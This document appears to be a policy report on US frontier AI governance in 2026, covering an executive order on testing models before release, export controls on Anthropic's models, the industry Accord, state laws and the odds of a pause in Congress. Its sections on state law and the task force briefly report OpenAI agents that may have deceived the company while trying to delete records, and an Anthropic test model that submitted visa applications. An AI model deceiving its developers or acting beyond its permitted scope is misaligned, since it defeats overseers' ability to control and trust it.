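Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, directing officials to design a voluntary system for examining the strongest models before release. Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, set off the process, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

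The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with several parts:

1. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will count as one.
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
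4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get the model early.

The tests measure only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone build a biological weapon would apparently not qualify. The 30 days come before the model is released to partners, so the public could wait longer.

Developers can decline to take part without breaking the law, and the order contains no penalties. It also doesn't require them to fix any problems the government finds.

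Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August, but the White House declined to publish it. On September 9, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to release it. It was still secret in mid-October. Outsiders therefore can't tell which models it covers, or whether a participating company may also share its model with a foreign government.

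### The export controls on Anthropic

Ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version on sale to the public. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

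Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It presumably could not reliably check every user's nationality.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a single company without public rulemaking. The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that it relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A person who willfully violates that act can go to prison for up to 20 years, the same maximum as in the Ban Act.

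Commerce withdrew the requirement on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Access began to return the next day. Bove (2026) called this a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

OpenAI faced a milder intervention that month. On June 26, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

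### Do these steps amount to licensing?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, thinks the government's steps already bind AI developers. He made the case in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare about what the public still doesn't know about the framework. He had set out his reasoning earlier for the Center. No single step creates a licensing system, he argues, but a company that has just watched the Commerce Department pull a competitor's models is unlikely to refuse a request to delay its own. OpenAI received such a request two weeks after the letter to Anthropic and waited for approval.

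Conner mainly worries about abuse. Because the rules are secret, he writes, an administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. It could also hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

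Some people outside the Democratic Party reached the same conclusion sooner. On the day OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6, a post on the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst kind of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after the model was already on sale. It added that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

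The administration says it does not license AI. The order expressly rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that in September the vice president was still praising the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. An analysis in Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose mandatory licensing through the order, because it names no statute that would allow it.

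Conner's account better fits how companies behaved in June. The administration didn't need the order to be mandatory, because export law already gave it a credible threat against Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* similarly argued that the White House opposes regulation in principle but intervenes case by case without clear rules.

But the process was less orderly than "licensing" suggests. A drug company can read the standards for approval, submit evidence and appeal a refusal, whereas Anthropic received only a letter. The controls also applied to sharing models with foreigners, not to training them. A team made up only of Americans could have kept building a stronger model throughout those 18 days, although losing foreign colleagues would have slowed it down.

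Ansari's pause would go further by stopping development at every leading company. A lasting pause would also need an act of Congress, though a president might try other powers first. The Institute for Law & AI lists the Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers among the most promising existing authorities for dealing with dangerous models.

### What the Accord's signers promised

The White House's main answer to the summer's incidents was the Accord, a two-page document that Trump and the heads of AI companies signed on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signers:

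- Sundar Pichai for Google
- Dario Amodei for Anthropic
- Mark Zuckerberg for Meta
- Greg Brockman for OpenAI
- Elon Musk for xAI, whose place SpaceX takes in later White House statements
- Jensen Huang for Nvidia

The signers agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control. First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. This includes checking for dangers in hacking, biology and chemistry, and making sure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from all three groups and oversees the fixes.

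For example, if an agent in a test starts sending messages to an outside server, the monitoring should catch it. If the monitoring misses it, the internal team should find out, and if that team never looked, the auditor should notice. A company with all of this in place might have discovered the Hugging Face attack sooner than OpenAI did. But the Accord sets no standard for how good the monitoring must be, and each company chooses its own auditor.

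The Accord creates no regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, but the signers accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. A company that ignored its promises would face embarrassment and perhaps an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. Using that power here would be untested.

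### The task force and its deadlines

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, oversees the Accord. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force adopted its charter at its first meeting on October 15, which began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

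After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders nonetheless told AI companies that late notification and inadequate corrections would "not be tolerated". One of its vice chairs, the defense official Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and similar problems early. There is no known penalty for failing to report.

The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force met the six companies and the White House announced the following deadlines:

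| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

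These dates make the Accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor. But meeting them would show little about the quality of the audits. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also write the minimum standards themselves. The last commitment is only an aim, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

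### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later training. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer has to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines in much the same way as the FRONTIER Act does. When it releases a new frontier model, it also has to publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and any work by outside evaluators. It must also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models it uses only internally. Employees who work on these risks can report serious dangers without losing their jobs.

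Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody, so this rule probably wouldn't have covered it even if OpenAI's models had been above the compute threshold. Some of OpenAI's agents may have deceived the company when they tried to delete records, but a model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

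The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million, and it is trivial for OpenAI or Google. The publicity and legal discovery that would come with a lawsuit may matter more than the fine.

### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a tougher bill than California's. That version, which Alex Bores helped write, would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

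Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amendments removed the rule against releasing dangerous models, lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and adopted California's thresholds for computation and revenue.

New York still differs in two useful ways. Developers have 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will also be able to write further rules and charge large developers for the cost of supervising them. Its staff can notice when a report is vague or missing, and the attorney general can then go to court.

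Companies that sell in Europe face stricter rules than either state's. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations generally have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to have a model withdrawn from the European market.

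### The federal campaign against state laws

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. The order set up a Justice Department group to sue states over these laws, and states that have them could lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to do that.

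In its best-known challenge to a state AI law so far, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's rules on discrimination by AI systems in April 2026. No federal lawsuit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act is known. These two laws may be harder to challenge in court, because they mostly require disclosure and companies already publish much of the required information. A developer could still argue that forcing it to describe its risks violates its right to free speech. Congress is more likely than the courts to undo the two laws, since the FRONTIER Act would replace most of both with federal duties.

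### The companies' own safety policies

The leading developers wrote safety policies before any state required them. For someone who wants a pause, the important promises are to stop if safeguards fall short. Companies have made these promises with growing reservations.

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was part of the first policy of its kind. In February 2026, the company replaced that promise with a weaker one. It now expects to delay development only if it considers itself the leader in the field and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. It gave much the same reason as in its June statement, that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace. In exchange, it promised a public list of safety goals and regular reports on risk.

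OpenAI's policy, revised in April 2025, has two levels of danger. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release. A model rated "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further work until it had specified them. The revised policy also lets OpenAI loosen its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar protections, as long as OpenAI announces the change and judges that overall risk won't rise much.

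GPT-6 Astra tested that promise, because OpenAI could not rule out that the model was Critical in hacking. OpenAI judged its own compliance and released the model anyway, so it must have concluded that its safeguards were good enough or that the policy allowed the release.

Meta promised in 2025 to stop developing a model if it found a critical risk that it could not reduce. Google DeepMind lists a halt only as one possible response when its protections are insufficient.

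SB 53 gives these policies some legal force, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published plan. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its plan by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without certain safeguards against misbehavior. OpenAI replied that its policy required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and admitted the wording was unclear. No fine is known to have followed.

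However, the law lets a company rewrite its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A promise to pause is therefore enforceable in California until the developer removes it.

### How the promises, laws and bills compare

The regulation Ansari demands would add the most at the federal level, where no statute requires developers to test their strongest models or report accidents. The table includes the Ratepayer Pledge because the White House offers it as an answer to public anger about AI, although the pledge covers only electricity.

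| Measure | Subject | Legal force | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Pledge | Power and grid costs of data centers | Voluntary | None | None |
| Accord | Monitoring, audits and board oversight of frontier models | Voluntary | None, though a White House task force tracks progress | None |
| State law (SB 53 and the RAISE Act) | Safety plans, disclosure and incident reports | Binding in California; binding in New York from January 1, 2027 | State attorneys general | California: $1 million per violation. New York: $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
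| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders against dangerous models | Bill, not yet law | Commerce Department, US attorney general and participating states | $1 million a day per violation; for defying an emergency order, $10 million a day and 10 years in prison |
| Ban Act | Ban on superintelligence and its precursors; pause on advanced AI | Bill, not yet law | New Department of Artificial Intelligence, with criminal cases presumably going to the Justice Department | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" for companies |

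## Could a pause or ban become law while Trump is president?

Congress is unlikely to enact a general pause on advanced AI or a permanent ban on superintelligence before Trump leaves office in January 2029. Democrats can pass a bill in the House on their own, but they need four Republican senators to bring most bills to a final vote. They would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives to override a veto. Binding regulation is more likely to pass, because several Republicans already support some form of it.

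### The seat count

From January, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two independents who caucus with them. They have won 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173 (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). Louisiana will fill the last two seats in runoffs on December 12, so Democrats will finish with 260 to 262.

These totals are close to the early counts of November 4, which suggested up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Lee (2026) points out in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* that no party has won a House majority this large since 1990, when Democrats took 267 seats.

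### From committee to the president

A bill normally starts in committee, where the chair decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. Most bills go no further. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions.

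If Democratic leaders refused to schedule a vote on the Ban Act, Casar could start a discharge petition, which forces a House vote once 218 members sign it. If no Republicans signed, he would need about 84% of House Democrats to sign.

The House and Senate both pass bills by a simple majority, but senators can filibuster, which means prolonging debate to prevent a final vote. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes. Democrats used this rule in September to stop the Republicans' bill on data centers' electricity costs.

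With every seat filled and every member voting, the arithmetic in January would be:

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed if all Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | None |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

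If Democrats won both Louisiana runoffs, they would need 28 House Republicans for an override instead of 30.

The figures in the last column are optimistic for a pause or a ban, because Democrats disagree about both. If 10 Democratic senators opposed Ansari's pause, its supporters would need 14 Republicans to end debate and 21 to override a veto.

Both chambers must pass the same text before a bill goes to the president. Trump would then have 10 days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it. If he did neither while Congress was in session, the bill would become law without his signature, so he could accept a popular AI law without endorsing it.

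Overrides are rare. Trump vetoed 10 bills in his first term, and Congress overrode him once, to pass the annual defense bill.

### Could Democrats drop the 60-vote rule?

Fifty-six senators are enough to change how the Senate applies its rules, but Democrats disagree about whether to do so. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) reports that some current and incoming senators want to reform the filibuster because it blocks useful laws, while others value the power it gives the minority party.

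Ending the filibuster would do little to help an AI bill that Trump opposes, since he could still veto it. It would help only if Republican senators were blocking a bill that Trump would sign, and many of them would probably drop their objections if he supported it.

A moderate bill might not need a rule change. Sarah Binder, a political scientist quoted in Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, thinks that a bill written to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more, because so few senators are near the political center. With 12 Republicans and all 56 Democrats, a bill would have 68 Senate votes, one more than it needs to survive a veto. But to get those votes, Democrats would have to give up their most contentious proposals, probably including a general pause.

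### Trump's position on binding rules

In September, Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. When the heads of the largest AI companies called for a slowdown and urgent federal legislation, he replied that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, as Hashim and colleagues reported. Two weeks later he signed the Accord, which is voluntary.

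Trump's position has not clearly changed since the election. On November 6 he said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne. On December 3 the White House set deadlines for the Accord but did not propose making it mandatory. Trump is not known to have said whether he would sign any of the AI bills lawmakers have released since the election.

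Before the vote, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). A White House spokeswoman has since told Stevenson that Trump is willing to work with Democrats, but not if they pursue "sham investigations and radical left policies". Democrats plan many investigations, so the offer may not mean much.

Trump's administration intervened against Anthropic and OpenAI in June, so he seems to object more to binding rules than to government power over AI companies. He might therefore accept a law that let his Commerce Department block dangerous models, since it would give a firmer legal basis to a power he already uses. Democrats would then have to decide whether to grant him that power.

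### Which Republicans favor limits?

Several Republicans support some kind of binding limit on AI:

- Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah is working with two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, on the SAFE AI Act. Their draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Department block unsafe models.
- Representative Jay Obernolte, Trahan's partner on the original FRONTIER Act, is still in talks with her about the stricter version but has not formally joined it.
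- Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee until January, supports a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue", according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.
- Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in federal testing before releasing their models.
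- Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas argues that Republicans should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

None of the five is known to support a general pause or a permanent ban on superintelligence.

Majority Leader John Thune may matter more than any of them. He has reportedly been negotiating an AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, though in October they appeared far from a deal. If Thune supported a bill, he could probably bring more than the four Republican votes needed to end debate.

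Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that other Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. One senator's objection can usually stop a bill from being fast-tracked, so this doesn't show how many Republicans would vote against the bills.

Republicans also have a new electoral reason to support limits. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers strongly influenced their choice of candidates. But overriding a veto would require a quarter of Republican senators and about a sixth of House Republicans to defy a president of their own party, which is much harder than supporting a bill he might sign.

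### Other routes and their limits

Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, such as the defense bill or the government funding bills. Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the financial firm Raymond James, suggested this to Reuters. Trump would then have to accept the AI rules or veto a bill with things most of Congress wants, such as a pay raise for soldiers. In his first term he vetoed a defense bill, and it was the only veto that term that Congress overrode.

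Lawmakers from both parties are already trying to add stricter chip export controls to this year's defense bill. This method suits short provisions with bipartisan support. It would be much harder to use for a general pause, because these bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, and Republicans could insist on removing the pause first. Congress usually finishes the defense bill in December, so AI rules in the 2027 bill might be a year away.

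Congress can also set conditions on federal money, such as forbidding agencies to buy AI from any company that refuses outside audits. Companies that want government contracts might comply, but the condition would not stop anyone from training a model with private money. Restrictions in annual spending bills generally expire unless Congress renews them.

A procedure called reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority. Congress might use it to tax large training runs, but a pause would probably not qualify, because any effect on the budget would be incidental to its purpose. Trump could also veto a reconciliation bill, so Binder expects Democrats to use the procedure more for messaging than for making law.

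The Congressional Review Act is even less useful here. It lets Congress cancel recent agency rules by a simple majority, subject to a veto, but Congress can't use it to impose new duties on AI companies.

Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's approval, and these may persuade other lawmakers that a law is necessary. On election night, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked about the number of trees it would take to print all the subpoenas. But if a witness refuses to comply, Congress has to either rely on Trump's Justice Department to prosecute or spend months or years in court.

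The Senate can also refuse to confirm Trump's nominees. Casey Burgat, who directs the legislative affairs program at George Washington University, told Stevenson this was "the number one thing" Democrats control alone. Schumer, whom Senate Democrats reelected as their leader on December 1, could hold up nominees until the White House published its secret framework for testing new models. Trump could respond by filling many posts with acting officials. He might also rather lose a nominee than accept a law he dislikes.

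If the Ban Act passed, its pause could not end until the new department was fully staffed, so the Senate could also prolong the pause by refusing to confirm a secretary.

### What do forecasters expect?

Hashim made the most optimistic forecast the morning after the election. He expected Congress to pass a law in the first few months of 2027 that was stronger than the original FRONTIER Act, with tough safety standards and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thought four Republican senators would be easy to find, because the defeat would embolden them to oppose Trump and because the AI industry's political spending had achieved little.

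Hashim gave several reasons why Trump might sign. Trump hates losing and might replace the advisers who led him to defeat. AI companies, wary of the new Congress and of a possible Democratic president in 2029, would soften their opposition. Public concern about AI would keep growing. Hashim admitted that nothing is certain with Trump.

Two weeks later, he was less confident that a federal law could pass quickly. In Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), *Policy can still work on short timelines*, he wrote that its prospects looked "grim" if lawmakers had only a few months before AI could improve itself without human help. He still put the odds "far from zero" and thought states were more likely to act quickly.

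Reuters reported that any AI legislation would face "steep odds" while Trump is president. Mills told Reuters that the probability was "much higher than people anticipate", partly because a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. Mills gave no number, so both claims could be true if a law is likelier than most investors think but still has less than an even chance.

Other specialists expect something smaller. Burgat sees little room for bipartisan legislation now. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that the threat of a veto favors light regulation. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute expects Democrats to pass some popular bills that they know Trump will veto, to show voters what they would do after the 2028 election.

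Hashim is persuasive about the Senate, where four votes is a small gap for a bill with some Republican support. His case is weaker on Trump, because it depends on Trump changing his mind, which the president had not publicly done a month after the election. Democrats also have to agree among themselves. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) quotes a party insider who said there was no plan, only "various tribes warring in the dark".

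### The odds for each demand

Regulation has a reasonable chance of becoming law. The easiest bills to pass would probably require companies to report incidents, keep the ability to shut down their models, or hire outside auditors. The largest developers have already promised to hire auditors by the end of December, so a law requiring this would change little for them. Trump would be less likely to sign a tougher law that required government approval for each new model. Its supporters might have to accept a weaker law or wait for a crisis.

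**A pause** on all advanced AI is unlikely under Trump. Few Democratic senators have endorsed one, and a bill would need Republican votes that nobody has identified. A serious accident could change this faster than any election, since lawmakers might accept a temporary halt in an emergency. Limited powers to stop or slow particular companies are more likely to become law. The SAFE AI Act would let federal officials limit how quickly a company's models improve, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, four months before he leaves office, and his appointees would decide whether to use them.

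A state could act sooner, because Trump can't veto state laws. In November a report commissioned by California's governor recommended giving the state power to cap AI's ability to improve itself and to order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature on these recommendations from January. Even Florida, under a Republican governor, has tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

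**A permanent ban on superintelligence** has the worst odds. It divides Democrats more than a pause does, and Trump wants the United States to win the race to build stronger AI. Irwin thinks such bans could now get serious consideration, but they are still far from having 60 votes in the Senate. The House might pass one as a statement for 2028 if Casar could find 218 supporters. Casar's narrower bill against AI that improves itself has more potential, because a growing number of lawmakers want to stop that research. The SAFE AI Act could achieve much the same by letting officials require meaningful human oversight of AI research, and it already has a Republican sponsor.
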